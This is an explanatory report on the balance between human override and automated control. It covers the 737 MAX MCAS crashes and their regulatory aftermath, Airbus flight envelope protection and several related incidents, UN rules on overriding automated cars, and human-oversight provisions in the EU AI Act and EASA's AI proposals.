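In these four cycles MCAS trimmed nose down for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose up for ten. He made up the difference by pulling on the control column. The force reached 103 pounds, while the certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull. By 23:31:46 the airplane was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the recording ended eight seconds later.

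The KNKT later had crews fly the same conditions in a simulator. They could control the airplane as long as they countered each activation with the trim switches. If they trimmed only in short bursts, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column, and after two full commands without any trimming, one participant called the column "too heavy". The previous flight had shown that the failure was survivable, but survival depended on the pilot continuing to trim while alarms, wrong readings and calls from air traffic control also needed attention.

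### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling crews to treat this kind of nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer. The airplane itself did not change, and four months later MCAS activated on the Ethiopian flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that both accident flights involved an extreme mistrim.

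According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators, this crew did use the cutout switches, and MCAS's next command had no effect. But the stabilizer was already well nose-down, and the first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain it was not working. Near the end of the flight the electric trim was working again. The pilots made two brief nose-up inputs, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer further nose-down.

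The switches had stopped further commands but had not reversed the effects of earlier ones. A procedure that relies on them works only if the crew first uses electric trim properly, and the Ethiopian crew had little time to do so at low altitude. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days.

### Boeing's reasoning

In late 2012, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated the effect of an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, on a scale that runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. Under this rating, an unwanted activation could have a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour, and Boeing did not have to trace each component failure that could cause it.

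The grade rested on four assumptions, which Boeing told the KNKT it used for all its models:

- Pilots will readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will immediately relieve any heavy force on the column by retrimming or by changing the airplane's configuration or flight conditions.
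- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

These were conventional assumptions, and the third came from an FAA circular on flight testing. Boeing tested them in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would. Pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the column getting heavier, and they could recover with the elevator alone. But the tests did not include a faulty vane, so the pilots did not face the stall warning or the conflicting instrument readings it would cause.

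Boeing kept the same grade after quadrupling the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees in 2016, because it considered the high-speed case the most severe and that case had hardly changed. The KNKT report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the low-speed case. In one place it repeats Boeing's account that pilots evaluated the full low-speed command in the simulator and rated it minor. Elsewhere it says no simulation covered the 2.5-degree limit.

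Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and concluded that they would be no worse than a single one, because the pilots would trim out each command. This conclusion follows from the third assumption, so the repeated case received no independent check. It was reasonable if the pilot understood what was happening. On flight 610 both pilots pulled promptly on the column, but otherwise the captain mostly behaved as Boeing expected and the first officer did not.

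The KNKT thought that pilots were responding to the force on the column and not to MCAS, which explains why their first reaction was quick and their trimming was slower. A runaway stabilizer also usually moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and started again seconds later. The House Transportation Committee's investigation highlighted a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". One slow response in a simulator does not show how often airline pilots would respond slowly, but it contradicted the assumption that pilots would respond quickly while Boeing could still change the design.

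The grade also determined how many sensors MCAS needed. The KNKT estimated that one vane had failed in about 500,000 flight hours across the MAX fleet, or a million hours of vane operation, since each airplane has two. That rate is acceptable for a major effect but ten times too high for a hazardous one. The estimate rests on a single failure. Boeing's longer record showed 25 stall warning activations, mostly from vane failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per ten million hours, close to the limit for a hazardous effect. If Boeing had graded the effect as catastrophic, relying on one vane would have been unacceptable at either rate, because no single failure may prevent an airplane from continuing safely to a landing.

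### The rules that applied to MCAS

MCAS was part of the Speed Trim System, which adjusts the stabilizer while a pilot flies by hand. The FAA classed it as stability augmentation, meaning automatic control that helps give the airplane acceptable handling. Section 25.1329 did not cover MCAS because it was not an autopilot, automatic thrust or a flight director. Even if the section had covered it, paragraph (l) could not have applied, because MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off.

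The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to an existing type, so its rules came from more than one date. According to an FAA notice (2016), Boeing had to meet either the rules listed in the old type certificate or those in force when it applied for the change, except where the agency agreed to earlier versions. The old certificate lists amendments only up to 25-77, which long predates the 2006 autopilot rule. The KNKT lists the MAX's certification basis as amendments up to 25-137, plus 25-141, with permitted exceptions. The amendments up to 25-137 include 25-119, which introduced the 2006 rule, the present section 25.1329, and the KNKT quotes that text. The 2006 version therefore probably applied, although an exception could have left parts of the autopilot under the earlier one.

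It was not entirely clear to the investigators whether the autopilot rule covered MCAS. The KNKT cited paragraph (g) of section 25.1329, on hazardous deviations in flight path, when it discussed how quickly pilots should react to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review the airplane's compliance with the whole section, but that recommendation did not single out MCAS.

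Four other groups of rules governed MCAS more directly:

- Sections 25.143 and 25.255 deal with pitch control. They set the 75-pound limit, along with 10 pounds for a force the pilot must hold for a long time, and require good handling when the airplane is out of trim by three seconds of normal trim movement. For MCAS that was 0.81 degrees, about a third of what one low-speed command could do.
- Section 25.671 requires that probable malfunctions of the flight controls have only minor effects and that the pilot can readily counteract them.
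- Section 25.672 deals with stability augmentation. The pilot must be able to make an *initial* response to a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal direction.
- Section 25.1309, the general rule on failures, also requires warnings of unsafe conditions.

Section 25.672 comes closest to a rule on overriding MCAS. A pilot could counter the first command by pulling, so Boeing could argue that the design complied. The rule did not expressly require that the pilot be able to counter a fifth command while still pulling against part of the first four. The guidance on section 25.1329 does address that kind of accumulation, but only with an autopilot engaged, and nobody applied the lesson of Nagoya to trim in manual flight.

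The warning requirement did not help the crews either. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show a message when the two vanes disagreed, but an error in the display software limited it to airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had bought that option, and Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017 and decided it did not affect safety, since pilots did not need the message to fly the airplane. This was consistent with its view that the vanes provided supplementary information, but by then MCAS was using the reading from one vane to move the stabilizer.

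### The 2020 repair

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), effective on 20 November 2020, required airlines to install new flight control software before the airplane could return to service. The new software differs from the old in several ways:

| | Original MCAS | MCAS after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane | Both vanes |
| If the vanes disagree | No effect on MCAS | A difference above 5.5 degrees for a set time switches off the whole Speed Trim System for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew |
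| Number of commands | A new one after each reset, while the angle read high | One for each high-angle event |
| Size of the commands | Up to 2.5 degrees, which could add up | Limited so that the column alone can still control pitch |
| Checks on the computers | Only one computer ran MCAS at a time | Each computer also monitors the other and stops erroneous trim commands |

Under the limit in the fourth row, the pilot must be able to control pitch with the column, without the electric trim or the hand wheel, whatever stabilizer position an MCAS command produces. MCAS still moves the stabilizer against a pilot who is pulling, because that is how it makes the column heavier, but only as far as the pilot can correct by pulling.

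Paragraph (l) does not guarantee that a pilot can overpower an autopilot with the column, but the directive guarantees this for MCAS on the 737 MAX. The directive requires sufficient control without stating a force in pounds. The other changes reduce how often a pilot will need that guarantee. If both vanes were wrong by a similar amount, the comparison would miss the fault, but the limit would still protect the crew.

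Several commenters, including the families of the people killed on flight 302, questioned whether the airplane should have MCAS at all, or whether MCAS should be allowed to stay off after a failure. The FAA answered that the handling rules apply to an airplane with everything working, and that the airplane needs MCAS to meet them. After a failure, the airplane must only be able to continue safely and land, as with an airliner that has lost an engine. Without MCAS, a pilot at a high angle of attack would not have the column force that MCAS adds, but could still lower the nose by pushing forward.

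This argument is sound if the airplane is safe without MCAS, which the FAA said it had confirmed by analysis, simulation and flight tests. The repair is also simpler if the airplane can do without MCAS, because the system can switch itself off when the two vanes disagree. The designers therefore did not need a third vane to determine which was right.

The directive also required the missing disagreement alert, greater separation of some trim wiring, a test of the vanes and a check flight for each airplane before it carried passengers again. In September 2020 the FAA had evaluated the procedures with the Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities, using airline pilots of varied experience. The four authorities concluded that 737 MAX pilots needed special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. Boeing had designed the airplane to avoid the expense of such training. European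 airlines must have an approved set of flight crew data before they put the airplane into service, according to the type certificate data sheet from EASA (2025). The current form of that data was first dated February 2021.

### Pilot response and later rules

The two crashes also led the NTSB to examine what manufacturers assume about pilots and how several alerts at once affect them. It reported in September 2019 and made seven recommendations to the FAA. By the time of the directive, the NTSB saw "positive progress" in how the new safety assessment for the 737 MAX treated uncommanded control movements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to hire more human factors specialists and to make sure that crews learn to handle an out-of-trim airplane.

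Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew. The requirement addresses the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Disclosure lets the agency's engineers question assumptions about pilots, but they still need evidence of how pilots behave.

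In August 2024 the FAA revised its system safety rules, including sections 25.671 and 25.1309. For new designs, the flight control rule now requires an indication to the crew when their primary controls are near the limit of their authority, as the European standards already did. On an airplane like flight 610's, the pilots would presumably have received this indication as the elevator neared its limit. They might then have realized that pulling harder would soon stop working, but an alert triggered by excessive trim would have come earlier.

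Section 25.1329 is unchanged, and the FAA's autopilot guidance still assumes the same pilot reaction delays as before the crashes. Automatic trim that runs while a pilot is flying by hand remains under the rules on flight controls, stability and system safety. Those rules can require a design as safe as the repaired MCAS, but they do not contain a general version of its column limit. For the next such function, a certification team would have to derive that limit from the safety assessment.

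## Flight envelope protection: airplanes that limit the pilot

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required that MCAS never move the stabilizer further than a pilot could correct by pulling on the column. Airbus has built most of its airliners on the opposite principle since the A320 of 1988. On the A320, A330, A340, A350 and A380, software enforces hard limits, which stop the pilot from exceeding certain speeds, angles and loads no matter how hard he pulls. Boeing's 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls grow heavier as the airplane approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

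Both designs are forms of flight envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the manufacturer has shown the airplane flies safely.

### Normal law and the sidestick

These airplanes are fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the elevator and other surfaces. Airbus pilots steer with a sidestick, a small lever beside the seat. Instructions called control laws turn its movements into commands, and the one that applies when everything works is called normal law.

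In normal law, pulling on the stick commands a load, measured in g, rather than an elevator position. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380-800 explain that the elevator moves to produce the load, then the elevator and stabilizer move together until the airplane is back in trim. If the pilot lets go, the airplane keeps to its new path. The pilot rarely needs to trim, but because the airplane stays trimmed, the stick doesn't pull against the pilot's hand as the airplane slows down, as it would in a conventional airplane. The FAA therefore required a separate warning for when the A380 is at low altitude and low speed with too little thrust.

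Angle-of-attack protection takes over when the airplane slows too far or the pilot pulls too hard. Past a threshold somewhat below the stall, the stick commands the angle of attack directly instead of a load factor. The angle returns to the threshold if the pilot releases the stick, and settles at a maximum still short of the stall if he holds it all the way back. Alpha floor, the function that added thrust at Nagoya, works alongside this protection.

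A firm push or pull on the sidestick disconnects an engaged autopilot. Paragraph (d) of the autopilot rule limits the jolt that may follow, and paragraph (l) covers the state of the airplane before the disconnection. The protections remain whether the pilot uses force on the stick or the disconnect button, because they are part of the computers that process every stick movement. If the computers lose data they need, they revert to a simpler mode called alternate law, which keeps the load limit but drops most of the other protections. A crew can also cause this by switching off the units that supply the data.

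### Two answers to a frightened pilot

The argument for hard limits is that they help a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. Without them, he has a second or two to judge how hard he can pull to clear it without stalling the wing, and a frightened person is likely to pull too little or too much. On an Airbus, which has hard limits, he can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, and the airplane climbs about as steeply as it can without stalling.

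The argument for soft limits is that pilots may face situations the designers did not foresee when they set the limits. Airliners must carry their limit load, usually 2.5 g, without permanent damage, and one and a half times that load without breaking. A hard limit at 2.5 g keeps pilots from using that reserve, even when they would accept bent wings to avoid hitting a mountain. The software also relies entirely on its sensors, whereas a pilot can compare instruments and look out of the window.

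A simplified calculation illustrates each side's concern. An airplane is diving at 20 degrees and 300 knots, and the pilot pulls out along a circular arc at constant speed.

| Pilot's response | Load | Height lost before leveling off |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls cautiously for fear of a stall | 1.5 g | 960 feet |
| Pulls fully, with a hard limit | 2.5 g | 320 feet |
| Pulls past a soft limit | 3.5 g | 190 feet |

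A hard limit saves a cautious pilot 640 feet if it gives him the confidence to pull fully, but leaves a determined pilot 130 feet worse off if it stops him from pulling further. Whether it helps overall depends mostly on how often pilots hesitate and how often they need more than the limit allows. A soft limit can also encourage a full pull, since the growing force shows the pilot where the limit is, but he still has to decide how far to go.

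A 1985 accident seems to support the second argument. A China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power on one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet. The crew recovered at about 5 g and landed the damaged airplane. At 2.5 g they would have needed much more height to recover. But hard limits would probably have stopped the airplane from rolling over.

Airbus gives the same answer more generally. When some pilots objected to losing the extra load in collision avoidance and upset recoveries, the company published research on the question. According to the FAA's summary, the research found that pilots rarely if ever use the extra load to avoid a collision, and that other features of the Airbus system would have prevented most, if not all, of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the limit load. Airbus had an interest in these findings, and the FAA reported them without saying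 whether it agreed. The second finding also assumes that the other features work.

### Approval one airplane at a time

American rules neither require nor forbid envelope protection. The FAA rejected the option of requiring it in 2004, partly because of cost and partly because it considered full protection more a matter of the whole flight control system's design than of the autopilot and its related functions. If a new design has a feature that the ordinary rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which become part of that model's certification basis and must provide safety equivalent to the existing standards.

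The FAA published its conditions for the A380 in the Federal Register on 11 April 2006, in the same issue as the new autopilot rule. The rule is meant to make overriding an autopilot safe, while the conditions allow the A380 to have limits that its pilots "cannot" override. The two are compatible because the conditions mainly concern how much freedom pilots have within each limit.

| Quantity | What the A380's software allows | What the FAA requires it to leave the pilot |
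|---|---|---|
| Load | No more than the structural limits | At least 2.5 g and minus 1 g, or 2 g and zero with the flaps out |
| Bank | 67 degrees | 65 degrees |
| Pitch | 30 degrees up, 15 down | Whatever emergency maneuvers need |
| Speed | No more than the maximum design speed | Normal flight up to the overspeed warning |
| Angle of attack | Less than the stall | Normal maneuvering, and a prompt way to lower the nose |

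The bank limit restricts the pilot little more than the load limit already does, since a level turn at 66 degrees of bank needs 2.5 g.

Three general conditions deal more directly with the pilot's authority. A protection must begin smoothly and must not conflict with the pilot's ability to change the airplane's path, speed or attitude as needed. A failure, including a sensor failure, must not limit the airplane so tightly that it can no longer maneuver safely. If the airplane gets outside the protected range anyway, the software must not hinder its recovery.

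The FAA had left the last of these out of its proposal through what it called an administrative oversight. Boeing, the only party that commented, pointed out that earlier conditions for Airbus models had included such a paragraph, and the FAA put it back.

The conditions do not require Airbus to set a hard limit on load. If a manufacturer sets the limit beyond the structural one, the FAA wants a "very positive tactile feel" in the control to deter the pilot from exceeding it by accident. That describes a soft limit, so the agency accepts both designs.

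Flight envelope protection also has a design benefit for manufacturers. Because the software stops the A380 from diving too fast, Airbus could propose a smaller margin between its cruising and maximum design speeds. The FAA agreed on condition that the protection fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours, or less than once in 1,000 if the crew is warned of a failure and slows down. Boeing objected that the FAA had held the 777's protections, which included one for bank angle, to the stricter limit. The agency replied that Boeing had never presented such warnings for the 777.

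The first conditions of this kind for the A320 took effect on 15 December 1988, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* on that family's dive speed. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) for the Bombardier BD-500 cover a similar protection against high angles of attack, and the agency proposed similar conditions for a Gulfstream business jet three years later. In its 2024 conditions for the A321neo XLR, the FAA still described its ordinary standards as inadequate for such systems, because it had written them for devices like stick shakers. Case-by-case approval lets the agency fit the terms to each design, but it also means that the general question of whether the pilot or the airplane should have final control has come up only in comments on particular airplanes. On the A380, only a competitor commented.

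### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructs what followed in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The airplane had three units that supplied the flight control computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and other data. At 04:40:26 Universal Time, the first unit began sending bursts of false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain flew by hand except for 15 seconds when he used the second autopilot. He received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings, and his speed and altitude readings fluctuated. He relied on the first officer's display and the standby instruments.

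The computers normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings and checked each against the other two to catch false data. If either deviated, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. One got through at 04:42:27, and the computers put the nose down.

The captain pulled back on the stick at once. For about two seconds the airplane did not respond, and it fell some 150 feet before responding normally. In all it lost 690 feet in 23 seconds, and the nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The load fell to minus 0.8 g, which threw almost everyone who was not strapped in to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

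Two minutes and 41 seconds later the airplane dived again, less violently. The captain pulled back, again with no effect for at least two seconds, and the airplane lost 400 feet. The crew then received a message that the protections were lost. There was no third dive, presumably because the airplane was no longer in normal law. Automatic trim had also stopped working, so the captain trimmed by hand. He landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

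The captain did nothing wrong and could not have stopped either command, each of which ended by itself. Still, a soft limit might not have spared many of the injured, because the upset was so abrupt that people without seat belts would have left their seats before any pilot could react. The stronger criticism is that bad data from one faulty unit out of three could move the elevator.

The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so the design was within the probability that certification allows for hazardous effects. According to a separate ATSB safety notice (2011), Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it. The maker of the data unit agreed to improve its self-test, although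 the investigators never found out exactly what had triggered the fault.

### Lufthansa flight 1829

Six years later, on 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 passengers took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. Eight minutes into the flight, one of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later a second stuck at 4.6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The third kept working, but a system that rejects the sensor that disagrees with the other two will in this situation reject the only correct reading.

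Neither stuck value was alarming during the climb. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the airplane nears the speed of sound, so the threshold for the protection falls too. Near the top of the climb it presumably fell below the stuck readings, and the computers responded as they would to an impending stall. The dive added speed, which lowered the threshold further.

With the autopilot off, the airplane began to descend. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, report that the crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 feet. By then the airplane had lost 4,000 feet, according to a summary of the interim report by the BFU (2015). Pulling on the stick could hold the airplane level but could not stop the protection from commanding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling.

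The crew resolved the problem with advice from the ground. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* recounts that maintenance staff first suggested switching off the third data unit. This had no effect, probably because it removed the only good sensor and left the two stuck ones in agreement. Twelve minutes later, after reviewing the data, the staff wrote that the first two angle readings seemed frozen and too high, and suggested switching off the first two units, or perhaps only the second. The crew switched off the second, the airplane reverted to alternate law, and the pilots no longer had to pull back on the stick. According to the summary of the BFU's report, however, the crew switched off two units. The airplane landed safely in Munich, and SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* records no injuries or damage.

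The pilots therefore had final authority, but through a switch that worked only if they knew which sensors to distrust. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX had the same weakness. Twelve minutes would have been far too long if this crew had been near the ground.

The outcome is also hard to reconcile with the FAA's condition on sensor failures, as later worded for the A380. The false readings had limited the airplane to an angle too small for level flight unless a pilot held the stick back. The condition's wording covers this hazard adequately, but the designers had not foreseen that two sensors might freeze at nearly the same angle.

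EASA issued an emergency directive on 9 December 2014, five weeks after the incident. EASA replaced it the next year with *Navigation* (2015), a directive on replacing angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family.

### When the protection is missing

An accident near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008 began with almost the same fault but had the opposite outcome. An A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner took off on a check flight with seven people aboard. Workers had rinsed the airplane three days earlier, and water had got into its angle-of-attack sensors. The water froze at about 32,000 feet and stopped two of the three vanes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They stayed stuck for the rest of the flight, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

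This time the stuck readings were too low. As the airplane slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen vanes still showed the angle for cruise, so the protection did not act. According to Albright's *Case Study*, the crew had no formal training or set procedure for such a flight. They had to improvise after a controller refused the maneuvers they had requested. The airplane stalled at low altitude, and all seven people aboard died.

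A working protection would very likely have prevented the Perpignan stall, so the accident is evidence for hard limits. It is also evidence that trusting those limits changes how crews fly. Without the protection, a crew would have had less reason to fly so slowly and so low, and would have treated the approaching stall as an emergency from the start.

US Airways flight 1549 is the best-known case in which the protection worked. In January 2009 the A320 lost thrust in both engines after striking geese near New York, and the captain landed on the Hudson River. Just before touchdown he held the sidestick fully back, and the airplane did not stall. All 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that the same software had weakened the airplane's response to his last pull, so the nose rose less than he wanted. It is unknown how the landing would have gone on an airplane with soft limits, or whether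 another pilot would have dared to pull as far.

### How far accident records can settle it

Counting these cases cannot settle the overall value of the protections. The published record probably understates their benefit, because an unwanted dive that injures passengers leads to an official report, while a stall that software prevented may appear only in an airline's flight data. The record also contains little evidence about what a soft limit would have changed, since investigators explain the accident that happened.

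Comparing whole fleets is not much more informative, because loss of control is so rare on modern airliners that chance would probably hide any difference. If, for illustration, one design were expected to have one accident and another two over the same number of flights, the safer design would still record at least as many accidents as the other about four times in ten. Airbus and Boeing airplanes also differ in age, routes, training and many other ways besides how firmly they limit the pilot.

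Records from ordinary flights and simulators could provide more evidence, because hesitant pulls and overshot limits are much more common than crashes. Researchers could count how often pilots on soft-limit airplanes stop short of the available performance in an escape maneuver, and how often a hard limit holds back a pilot with good reason to go further. Airbus has published research on part of the second question. Even a full count would not settle how to weigh a pilot the software saved against one it wrongly overruled.

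## Human override in rules for automated cars and AI systems

The hard limits on an Airbus determine in advance whether the pilot or the software prevails when they disagree, and rules for automated cars have to do the same. The car rules are the closest parallel to the autopilot rule because they also deal with a person who pushes on a control while a machine is steering. European rules on artificial intelligence (AI) cover a much wider range of systems, most of which have no wheel or column to push. They give people broad powers to overrule a system but specify little about how the system should behave when someone uses them.

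### Force on the steering wheel

Many countries, including Japan and those of the European Union, apply vehicle regulations that governments agree on at the United Nations in Geneva, and recognize each other's approvals under them. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment, including software that keeps a car in its lane or helps to park it. The regulation classes this software as assistance. The driver stays in primary control and can override it at any time "by deliberate action", for example to avoid an object on the road.

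The 2018 changes also covered emergency steering, in which the car briefly swerves by itself to avoid a collision. An amendment from the United Nations (2018) requires that a driver be able to override the swerve with no more than 50 newtons (about 11 pounds) of force on the wheel.

The FAA's figure of 25 pounds for some autopilots is a push hard enough to show that the pilot intends to override, whereas the 50-newton limit for cars lets the driver override without much force. Section 25.1329 sets no such limit for the control column.

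In 2026, regulators were still revising two versions of Regulation 79, the 03 and 04 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists proposals from that year on matters such as remote-control parking, approval marks and software identification, but none of its summaries mentions the force needed to override. More capable assistance systems can now get approval under a newer United Nations regulation, No. 171, which also leaves responsibility with the driver.

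### A car that judges the driver's push

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It allows an "automated lane keeping system" to operate at up to 130 kilometers per hour (81 mph) on roads that have a barrier between opposing directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. While active, the system performs the whole driving task and must handle every situation, including its own failures.

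The driver can still override the system by pushing on the wheel with enough force and for long enough to pass a threshold, which exists to prevent accidental overrides. The regulation gives no figure for this threshold, so the manufacturer chooses it and justifies it to the organization that tests the car.

The threshold must also vary with whether the driver is paying attention. The car has to check this while the driver is pushing, and it counts the driver as attentive if at least one of these is true:

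- The driver's gaze is mainly on the road ahead.
- The driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors.
- The driver's head movements are mainly directed toward driving.

The threshold is presumably higher for a driver who meets none of these criteria. Someone who knocks the wheel while reaching into the back seat would then have less effect than someone who pushes equally hard while watching the road. The car thus has evidence of the driver's intent besides force, which is all an autopilot measures.

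That evidence can mislead when a driver looks up from a film and sees a truck drifting in from the side, because he is looking out of the side window and not at the road ahead or a mirror. Whether the car counts this as attention depends on how the manufacturer interprets the third criterion. If the car does not count it, it resists the driver more just when he has seen something the car may have missed.

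Different rules apply to the pedals. Braking harder than the system overrides its control of speed. Manufacturers may let the accelerator override it too, as long as the car still meets the regulation. But braking without holding the wheel does not switch the system off, and the car keeps steering. This avoids leaving nobody in control, which the autopilot's disconnect warning is also meant to prevent.

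The regulation also lets the car limit the driver's control in two cases. If it detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent risk of collision, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. If it is already braking or swerving to avoid a crash, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. Under the regulation, a collision risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, could no longer prevent the collision.

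Suppression works like a hard limit, but it depends on what the car's sensors detect around it rather than on the strength of the car's structure. The case for suppression is stronger in cars than in airplanes in one respect, because the fatal error is often simple, such as steering into an occupied lane. As on the Lufthansa A321, however, bad sensor data can cause the software to overrule a human who is right, for example when a car's sensors report a vehicle that is not there.

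The regulation's introduction nevertheless states that the driver can override the system "at any time". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Britain proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, a change then under review. "Deactivate" would be only slightly more accurate, since the car may delay deactivation too. The supplements adopted from 2023 to 2025 dealt with other subjects, such as lane changes and data recording, and their summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) do not mention the override provisions.

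### Ten seconds, then a stop

When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to take over. The signal must be visible and either audible or felt. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar cue, unless the car is standing still. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops. The system keeps driving for at least ten seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, changing lanes to reach a safer place if it can. It may start this maneuver immediately only if there is a severe failure.

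The car must also keep checking that the driver is able to take over. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it detects fewer, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue the transition demand.

Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h and the car takes as long to respond as the rules allow. It may take 30 seconds to conclude that he is unavailable, warn him for 15 seconds, and spend another 10 seconds demanding that he take over. Braking at 4 meters per second squared, the normal maximum for this maneuver, then takes 9 seconds. The car stops about 64 seconds after his last sign of attention, having traveled 2.1 kilometers.

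The car does not depend on the driver during that minute. The FAA's tests assume that a pilot takes over within a few seconds, because an autopilot may disconnect immediately and an airplane cannot pull over. Regulation 157 can give the driver more time because it makes the system responsible for stopping the car, and a stationary car is usually safe. The regulation also allows steering support to fade out gradually after deactivation, so that the driver can get used to the wheel.

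In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, along with amendments that keep some 90 existing regulations applicable to vehicles without traditional driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But the version under the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals, draft Regulation 185, will take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. It will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them object.

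In a car with no steering wheel, nobody on board can override the steering by force. At most, a passenger or a remote operator can ask the car to stop, and it has to find a safe place by itself.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies this kind of oversight to software in general. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and assisting the police. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

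- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

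The Act requires the organization using the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

The last two powers differ in what they require of the designer. A bank employee needs only permission and time to think to disregard a credit score. Reversing an output requires that its effects can be undone, and stopping a system safely requires someone to have worked out what a safe state is, which Article 14 does not define. Switching off a recommendation program is usually enough, but stopping software that controls a chemical process halfway through may be the most dangerous option, just as disconnecting an autopilot leaves the stabilizer wherever the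 autopilot had moved it.

The clause on over-reliance is weak for a similar reason. Suppliers must enable people to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely, but might think a sentence in the instructions is enough. A written caution was not enough at Nagoya. Article 14 itself sets no test of whether overseers notice errors, though technical standards under the Act may.

The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

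Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to airliners or cars. The Act leaves both to their own safety laws and obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For aviation, EASA does most of that work.

### EASA's proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these to specific areas of aviation. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts a final version.

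EASA grades AI by how much authority it leaves to the person. Level 1 systems assist, for instance by suggesting a route. Level 2 systems work with a person and may carry out decisions themselves, while the person supervises and can step in. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) divides Level 3, advanced automation, into systems whose decisions a human can override and those whose decisions a human cannot. It suggests that the second kind could keep an aircraft safe after human oversight has been lost. An example would be software that lands an airplane whose only pilot has collapsed.

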